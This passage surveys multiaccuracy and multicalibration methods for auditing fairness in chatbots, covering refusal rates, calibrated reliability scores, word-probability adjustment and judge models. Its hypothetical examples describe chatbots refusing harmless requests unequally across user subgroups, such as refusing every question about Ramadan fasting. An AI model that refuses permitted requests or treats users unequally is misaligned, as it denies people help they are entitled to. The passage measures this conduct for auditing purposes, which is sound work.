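An auditor who knows how often the guesses are wrong can at least limit how much they hide. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study models that predict probabilities. The auditor has people's features and outcomes but not their sensitive attributes. Someone else has features and attributes but not outcomes, and uses them to build a proxy $\hat g$ that guesses who belongs to the true subgroup $g$. If the proxy is wrong for a share $e$ of the population, then

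$$\big|E[g\,(f-Y)]\big|\ \le\ \big|E[\hat g\,(f-Y)]\big|+\min\big(e,\ \sqrt{e\times\text{MSE}}\big),$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability, $Y$ the outcome and MSE the model's mean squared error. The auditor can compute everything on the right.

The bound holds because the two averages differ only through people whom the proxy misclassifies. These people make up a share $e$ of the population, and a prediction can't be off by more than 1, so the difference is at most $e$. The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and gives a better bound when the model's mean squared error is smaller than $e$. Bharti and colleagues prove that the same correction works for multicalibration error, and that no smaller correction would be valid for every population.

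They tested the method on datasets whose sensitive attributes they knew but withheld. The table shows the largest multicalibration error that the true groups could have, before and after they corrected a decision tree on the proxy groups:

| Prediction | Withheld attributes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
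| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

These bounds are loose because the errors are weighted by each group's share of the population. A limit of 0.13 allows an average error of 65 percentage points in a group that makes up 20% of people, and it doesn't constrain the error at all in a group that makes up less than 13%. Bounds for individual groups can be tighter. In the income data, the proxy for Black women was wrong for only 2.7% of people, but even this error rate gives an informative bound only if Black women make up more than 2.7% of the population.

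In the example with two attributes, the guesses misclassify 2.6% of all users, more than the 1% who belong to the subgroup. A proxy that put nobody in the subgroup would misclassify only 1%, but the bound would still give no information about how the model treats the subgroup's members.

Correcting the model doesn't solve this, because it leaves the proxy's errors unchanged. Two other models in the X-ray experiment had errors of only about 0.03 on the proxy groups, yet their bounds were 0.11 and 0.12. Lowering the bound also doesn't prove that the model has improved for the true group, only that the worst possible error is smaller.

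One privacy advantage of the method is that nobody needs a dataset containing both sensitive attributes and outcomes for the same people. But it still assigns a guessed race or sex to everyone in the audit, and for chatbot users it would require a representative sample of people willing to disclose their attributes along with their conversations. Asking volunteers directly avoids the guessing, and Abeliuk and colleagues suggest starting with PRISM, a dataset that links conversations to information about the participants. Small subgroups remain hard to protect with either approach. If only one person in the data has some combination of attributes, publishing the refusal rate for that combination reveals how the chatbot treated that person, and withholding it leaves the subgroup out of the audit.

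## Applying multigroup guarantees to generated text

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration compare predicted probabilities with recorded outcomes. A chatbot's answer isn't a prediction, and there is usually no record of what the chatbot should have said. Researchers have still found ways to apply these or similar guarantees to generated text. Some of these methods only measure the chatbot's behaviour, while others change the text.

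### Treating refusals as the outcome

Let $Y$ be 1 if the chatbot refuses a request and 0 if it answers, and let $b$ be the overall refusal rate. Suppose a predictor gives every user the same score, $f(x)=b$. Its mass-weighted error on a subgroup $g$ is $E[g(x)(b-Y)]$, which is the subgroup's mass-weighted disparity with the sign reversed, by the identity behind the search for the worst-treated subgroup. The predictor is therefore $\alpha$-multiaccurate exactly when no subgroup has a mass-weighted disparity larger than $\alpha$. This makes an audit of refusals a multiaccuracy test of a constant predictor, so the search methods, hardness results and sample sizes for multiaccuracy all apply.

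The method for correcting a predictor doesn't correct a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of requests overall and 14% of those from some subgroup. The correction algorithm would raise the predicted rate for that subgroup to 14%, but the chatbot would still refuse its members just as often. A bank can correct a loan model by correcting its scores, but a chatbot's developer has to change the behaviour that the predictions describe, and the theory of multiaccuracy has no procedure for that.

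The result also depends on what people ask. Let $r$ be the type of request and $b(r)$ the refusal rate for that type among all users. A subgroup's disparity then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y-b(r)\mid g=1]}_{\text{treatment within request types}}+\underbrace{E[b(r)\mid g=1]-b}_{\text{mix of requests}}.$$

In the previous section's example, two groups had refusal rates of 2.8% and 6.4% only because one of them asked more medical questions. If each group is half of all users, the overall rate is 4.6%. If the auditor tests the constant prediction of 4.6%, the second group has a mass-weighted disparity of 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.009. If the auditor tests the prediction $b(r)$ instead, the error is zero for both groups. Sending every request under every identity also removes the disparity, because all groups then have the same mix of requests.

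Choosing the request types takes judgement, because types that are too broad leave some of the mix effect in place and types that are too narrow can hide a real problem. Suppose a chatbot refuses every question about fasting during Ramadan. If "Ramadan fasting" is a request type, the predictor correctly predicts those refusals and the audit finds nothing, although nearly all the people affected are Muslim. It is safer to report both the part of the disparity that request types explain and the part they don't.

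The auditor also has to hold constant the model version, the developer's hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the definition of a refusal. The developer may change any of these soon after the audit.

### Scores for how reliable an answer is

Another approach gives each answer a score, such as the probability that it is false, and calibrates the score within groups. Calibration needs a recorded outcome to compare the score with, which is available for factual accuracy but not for tone.

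In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two small models write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a dataset of Google queries. A language model split each biography into claims and labelled each claim true or false. Each claim also received a rough confidence score, such as the share of repeated biographies of the same person that contained it. The 77 overlapping groups were defined by single attributes of the people described, such as sex, and by pairs of attributes.

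Liu and Wu compared ordinary calibration methods with versions that use the groups. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B with the repetition score. Each number is the square root of their squared error, which is roughly the typical gap between the score and the true rate, in percentage points.

| Method | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 57 | 65 |
| Histogram binning (corrects each range of scores) | 9 | 28 |
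| The same, group by group (multicalibration) | 2 | 12 |
| Platt scaling (fits a logistic curve) | 1.5 | 24 |
| The same, with an indicator for each group | 1.2 | 8 |

Platt scaling appears almost perfectly calibrated over all claims, but its error is about 24 points in at least one group. Noise in small groups inflates every method's measured error, but it can't explain the drop from 24 points to 8 with the other method, because both were tested on the same groups. The improvement is larger than most that Hansen and colleagues found for ordinary prediction models, probably because these confidence scores hadn't been trained to predict whether a claim is true.

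In a second experiment, Liu and Wu deleted doubtful claims until everything left in a biography was true with a chosen probability, between 50% and 90%. Standard methods met the target on average, but in some settings missed it by about 10 points in a typical group. Using the groups helped, though much less than it had for individual claims. This method changes the text, and its disadvantage is that it probably removes more claims from the biographies of groups the model has little information about.

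Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, add groups based on how the model reasoned. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks and used a language model to label each chain of reasoning, for example by whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. For one set of computer security answers, a predictor calibrated by topic gave an average confidence of 76.1%, close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of answers were correct when the reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The predictor's errors on these two groups cancelled within the topic, as errors for men and women can.

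Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups reduced the predictor's mean squared error on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Topics only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that matter for their own sake, such as medical questions, from groups that are useful only for exposing errors. They prove that extra groups can lower the final error only if they reveal mistakes that the existing groups miss, though revealing such mistakes doesn't guarantee an improvement. An auditor could apply the same idea to users by adding traits of the answer to a family of user subgroups. However, the groups in these two papers are topics, reasoning traits and people written about, so neither paper shows that scores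 are equally reliable for different users.

Calibration makes the score reliable but does not correct the generated text. If 40% of a chatbot's claims about one group are false and 10% of its claims about another are, a multicalibrated score reflects both rates correctly, but the chatbot still makes the same mistakes. A developer who then withholds every answer with more than a 30% chance of being false will withhold far more answers about the first group.

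### Adjusting the model's word probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, so a developer can try to impose a guarantee on those probabilities. Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, generalise multicalibration to outputs that are lists of numbers. Let $f(x)$ be the adjusted output for prompt $x$, $h$ the original model's output and $\mathcal D$ the distribution of cases. An output satisfies *generalised multicalibration* if

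$$E\big[\langle s(f,x,h,y,\mathcal D),\,g(f(x),x)\rangle\big]\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } g\in G.$$

Here $s$ is a list of errors, one for each number in the output, and $g$ selects which cases and which numbers to check. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If $f(x)$ is a single probability, $s=f(x)-y$, and $g$ marks a subgroup, this is ordinary multiaccuracy, provided $G$ also contains each $g$ with its sign reversed.

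For text, let $p(x)$ be the list of word probabilities after prompt $x$, and let $s$ be the difference between $p(x)$ and its average over all prompts. Let $g$ be 1 for the words in some set $U$ when the prompt belongs to a group $A$, and 0 otherwise. The condition then becomes

$$\Pr[x\in A]\times\big|\Pr[\text{word}\in U\mid x\in A]-\Pr[\text{word}\in U]\big|\le\alpha.$$

This is the usual limit on mass-weighted disparity, where the behaviour is "the model produces a word from $U$". For example, if half the prompts are about men and half are about women, a limit of 0.002 means that the probability of a male-stereotyped job title can differ by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two groups.

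The algorithm searches for a group and word set that break the limit. If the words are too likely for that group, it subtracts a small amount from the probability of each word. If they are too unlikely, it adds the same amount. It then replaces the result with the nearest valid probability distribution and repeats.

The proof that this stops needs four assumptions:

1. Some overall quantity has $s$ as its gradient and changes smoothly. For text, it is half the variance of the word probabilities across prompts.
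2. Moving to the nearest valid output doesn't increase that quantity.
3. The corrections have bounded size.
4. The quantity starts at a finite value and has a lower limit.

For text, each correction lowers the quantity by at least $\alpha^2/(2B)$, where $B$ is the number of words in the largest set. Since the quantity starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, the algorithm makes at most $2B/\alpha^2$ corrections. If the largest set has 30 words and the limit $\alpha$ is 0.002, the worst case is 15 million corrections.

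The quantity is smallest when the model gives the same word probabilities after every prompt, which would make the model useless. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, but starting from the original model and stopping as soon as the limit holds protects against it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. The prompts mentioned men or women, and the six word sets included pleasant words, unpleasant words and stereotyped jobs. In the main experiment, the algorithm reduced the weighted disparities to below 0.002, and the model's average error in predicting randomly hidden words barely changed (from 9.9291 to 9.9285).

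Results were weaker over ten repetitions, with the average disparity still above 0.002 in three of the 12 combinations of sex and word set. For pleasant words in prompts about men, it rose from 0.0026 to 0.0031, although the variation between runs was large enough to explain the increase. Too little data is one plausible reason that some disparities stayed above 0.002. Hoeffding's inequality, which is pessimistic here, would require about 770,000 prompts for that precision, and one of the two datasets had only 503 sentences.

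A developer could use the same method for user subgroups, but checking single words can miss differences between whole answers. Suppose a chatbot rates men's essays "very good" or "not bad" and women's essays "very bad" or "not good", each half the time. Every word appears equally often in each position for both sexes, so the chatbot passes a check on single words even though the ratings have opposite meanings. This is fairness gerrymandering with words in place of attributes. The auditor could also check "prompts from women where the text so far ends in *very*", but the number of such contexts grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

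### Who appears in the output

Some guarantees for generated text apply to groups in the output rather than groups of users. In *Representative Language Generation*, Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025) study an abstract generator that receives valid examples from an unknown language one by one and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. They also require that, at every step, the chance of generating a member of each group be close to that group's share of the distinct examples received so far. For example, a generator that has received equal numbers of cats, dogs and rabbits can't produce only cats.

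Peale and colleagues prove that this is possible in many settings. With finitely many candidate languages and finitely many non-overlapping groups, the generator produces only valid output after seeing a fixed number of distinct examples. With a countably infinite list of languages and of possibly overlapping groups, a generator can eventually succeed if the groups meet a further condition. However, even with finite lists, no generator can succeed in all cases if at each step it can ask only finitely many questions of the form "is this example in that language or group?". Such questions are enough when the representation requirement is dropped.

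Peale and colleagues relate their condition to multiaccuracy and multicalibration, but it protects different people than they do. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of recommendations for medicine and nursing. If half of a chatbot's users are women, it can match those proportions exactly by recommending medicine to every man and nursing to every woman. A model that meets the condition also reproduces any imbalance in the data.

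Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) prove in *Equalized Generative Treatment* that a model can generate every group in the right proportion and still imitate one group much worse than the others. In their example with two groups, three models have the same overall distance from the true data. One is almost equally accurate for both groups, while the other two each have a distance of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. They also find gaps between men and women in real image and text generators after forcing the proportions to match.

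Vérine and colleagues propose requiring similar quality for every group, and show that this requirement makes the model's overall quality depend on the group that is hardest to imitate. They therefore recommend training that improves the worst-served group. The same idea would suit groups of chatbot users if auditors agreed on a measure of quality.

### Why auditors test chosen features of the text

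Under the most ambitious guarantee, a predictor would state the probability of every possible answer, and an auditor would check whether those probabilities are right. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, show that this check is infeasible with many possible outcomes, because deciding whether a predictor over $k$ outcomes is perfectly calibrated or far from every calibrated predictor can take a number of samples exponential in $k$.

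Their proof uses a huge set of predictions, each of which is a list of $k$ probabilities quite different from the others. In one world, the outcome is drawn from the stated probabilities each time a prediction is made, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the other, each prediction's outcome is drawn once from those probabilities and then fixed, so the predictor is badly wrong. As in the example from Derhake and colleagues with exponentially many types of people, the two worlds look identical until the same prediction occurs twice. The number of samples this takes is roughly the square root of the number of predictions, and the number of predictions grows exponentially with $k$. For a language model, $k$ is in the tens of thousands even for a single next word.

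Gopalan and colleagues find a weaker guarantee that auditors can check. It requires the total probability of every *set* of outcomes, such as "cat or dog", to be close to calibrated. Checking each outcome separately wouldn't ensure this. For a chatbot, the predicted rates of refusal and of evasion could each be calibrated while the predicted chance that a user gets no help is wrong. The number of samples and the running time grow as $k^{O(1/\alpha)}$, which is polynomial in $k$ for any fixed error $\alpha$ but impractical for whole answers.

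Auditors therefore choose features of the text in advance, such as whether an answer refuses, recommends a doctor or mentions a salary. Each feature is either present or absent in an answer, so the reduction for refusals applies to it too. The required sample grows slowly with the number of features. In the earlier example with 9,765,625 subgroups, testing 1,000 features instead of one raises it from 24,700 users to 33,400. However, an audit can't find differences in features that nobody chose.

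### Comparing the meaning of whole answers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, try to avoid choosing features. Their method, FiSCo, collects several of the audited model's answers to the same question for each of two groups and splits each answer into claims. For each pair of answers, a language model then counts the claims in one answer that the other supports. If answers for different groups agree less than answers for the same group, the audited model treats the groups differently.

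To test this, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 82 questions for people with deliberately different profiles, such as a recent graduate and a man with ten years of experience. FiSCo correctly distinguished sets of answers for the same profile from sets for different profiles 70% of the time. Measures based on toxicity or sentiment mostly scored about 50%, which seems to be chance level, because the toxicity measure gave nearly every answer the same score. The best alternative, a measure of word overlap, reached 67%. FiSCo was better at detecting differences in content, but it was still wrong in 30% of cases that should have been fairly easy.

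Its significance test also overstates the evidence for differences between groups. Ten answers per group give 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them, and the test treats these 190 pairs as independent although they come from only 20 answers. It will therefore flag more than 5% of questions even when identity has no effect on a model's answers. The flagged shares for nine models ranged from 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender to 37% for Mistral 7B on race, and some of these flags are probably false. An auditor could fix this by shuffling the group labels among the 20 answers many times and recomputing the comparison after each shuffle.

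FiSCo also compares only two groups at a time, so comparing every pair of 1,000 subgroups takes 499,500 comparisons. When it finds a difference, the result doesn't show which group got the better answer.

### Tone and the errors of judge models

A log records whether the chatbot refused, but not whether its tone was right. An auditor can replace the missing outcome with a judge model's rating. Let $J$ be the judge's rating of an answer and $T$ the rating that careful human readers would give, both between 0 and 1. With bars for averages over all users, the measured disparity is

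$$E[g(J-\bar J)]=E[g(T-\bar T)]+E[g(e-\bar e)],\qquad e=J-T.$$

If the judge's error is the same for every group, the last term is zero and the error doesn't affect the measured disparity. If the error varies by group, the audit can report a disparity that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Suppose 2% of answers are condescending in every group and the judge catches 80% of them, but it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers to most users and 10% of those to users who write in dialect. The audit will find rates of 6.5% and 11.4%, a gap of about 5 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal.

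Judges may well vary in this way. In OpenAI's study of user names, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters much less closely for race than for gender.

Multiaccuracy is useful here in its original form, because human ratings give the auditor an outcome to compare with the judge's score. If the judge's mass-weighted error is at most $\alpha$ in every subgroup and in the whole population, the measured disparity in any subgroup is within $2\alpha$ of what human readers would find. Checking that error bound for 9,765,625 subgroups at $\alpha=0.02$ would take about 98,900 human ratings. It would be cheaper to use the judge to find subgroups with apparent disparities, then have people rate fresh answers from those few. This catches false alarms but misses disparities that the judge's errors conceal.

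Human readers have biases too, and they disagree about what counts as condescending. An audit of tone can therefore only establish how a stated group of readers would rate the answers.

### Adaptation that users want

Equal refusal rates are a sensible default, with exceptions such as stricter limits for children, but tone should often differ between groups. A ten-year-old who asks about insulin needs simpler words than a nurse, and a grieving user may want more warmth than someone fixing a spreadsheet. An auditor who treats every difference as a fault would push developers towards one style for everybody.

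The auditor could replace the constant prediction with a target $t(x,r)$, the behaviour that a user with attributes $x$ should get for request $r$, and test whether $E[g(x)(Y-t(x,r))]$ is small for every subgroup. The mathematics stays the same, but someone has to choose the target. A developer's published policy can often supply the target for refusals, whereas for tone a developer could write almost any target after the fact, including one that describes what the model already does.

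A better approach is to separate what users ask for from what the model infers about them. A chatbot serves users well by simplifying its answer when they request it, but if it simplifies because a user has a foreign name, it is guessing and may withhold detail the user wanted. An auditor can test for this by adding an explicit request for a technical answer to every prompt. Any remaining gap between identities is hard to defend as adaptation that users wanted. Facts, warnings and options are also easier to hold constant than style, because a nurse and a child both need to know that an insulin overdose is dangerous.

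### Conversations with many turns

Most audits examine one answer to one request. In a conversation, two users who send the same first message may soon send different ones. If each answer can lead to ten kinds of reply, there are 100,000 possible paths after five replies, and the auditor can no longer compare matching conversations.

Small differences can also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of messages from one subgroup and 4% from other users, independently at each turn. Over ten turns, 40.1% of the subgroup and 33.5% of other users will get at least one refusal, so a gap of one percentage point per message grows to nearly seven points.

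An auditor can treat the whole conversation as one observation and record whether the user ever got the help they asked for, and the reduction to multiaccuracy still holds. But in real logs, a subgroup's later requests may differ because of how the chatbot treated its members earlier, and adjusting for those requests could remove part of the unfairness from the estimate. Simulated users avoid this problem but may behave in stereotyped ways.

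### How the choice of prompts affects the result

A multigroup guarantee holds for one population of users and requests. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is the main reason why research on fairness in generative models makes so little progress: each audit uses different prompts, settings and scoring methods, so nobody can compare the results. They illustrate this with 3,200 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about Christian and Muslim men and women. Among these four groups, the highest rate of stereotyped keywords was:

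| Type of text requested | Highest rate in any group |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Human resources memo | 4% |

An auditor with a 5% alarm threshold would flag the model on stories but pass it on memos. The worst rate also varied from 9.4% to 12.5% across reruns of the same prompts with different random seeds.

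This is good evidence that the amount of stereotyping depends on the task, but weaker evidence about unequal treatment. The rate for stories exceeded 5% in all four groups, and the groups' averages over the four tasks differed little. An auditor can deal with part of the problem by defining subgroups by request as well as user, for example "Muslim women in story prompts". Using four types of request multiplies the number of subgroups by about four. This hardly affects the sample size needed for mass-weighted disparities, but a precise rate for each smaller subgroup requires more data.

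Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers and researchers publish a "Fairness Card" with every fairness claim, stating the prompts, sampling settings, treatment of refusals and scoring method. They acknowledge that people could still choose flattering prompts. FiSCo reduces the auditor's dependence on chosen features, while the card discloses the choices that remain, including the 70 scenarios from which FiSCo's questions come.

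### Verdicts on refusals and tone

Multigroup guarantees apply to audits of refusals with little change, because a refusal is visible in the answer, people can agree on how to define it, and the test is the same as for a loan or a job offer. An auditor who fixes the population of users and requests can make claims about millions of subgroups with known error, although small groups and searching across subgroups pose the usual difficulties. The guarantees don't ensure that disparities are repaired well by the developer, who could satisfy any limit on them by refusing well-treated users more often. An audit should therefore also report how many harmless requests the chatbot refuses overall.

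Guarantees about tone apply only to the score and prompts used in the audit. They can support a claim such as "on these 500 requests for career advice, human readers did not rate the answers to any listed subgroup as much less respectful than average". No current method supports the broader claim that a chatbot speaks equally well to everyone, because that would require an accepted standard for the tone each user should get. Audits of tone are still worth doing to find bad cases, since readers can recognise a problem such as a chatbot mocking a user's schooling without a theory of ideal tone.
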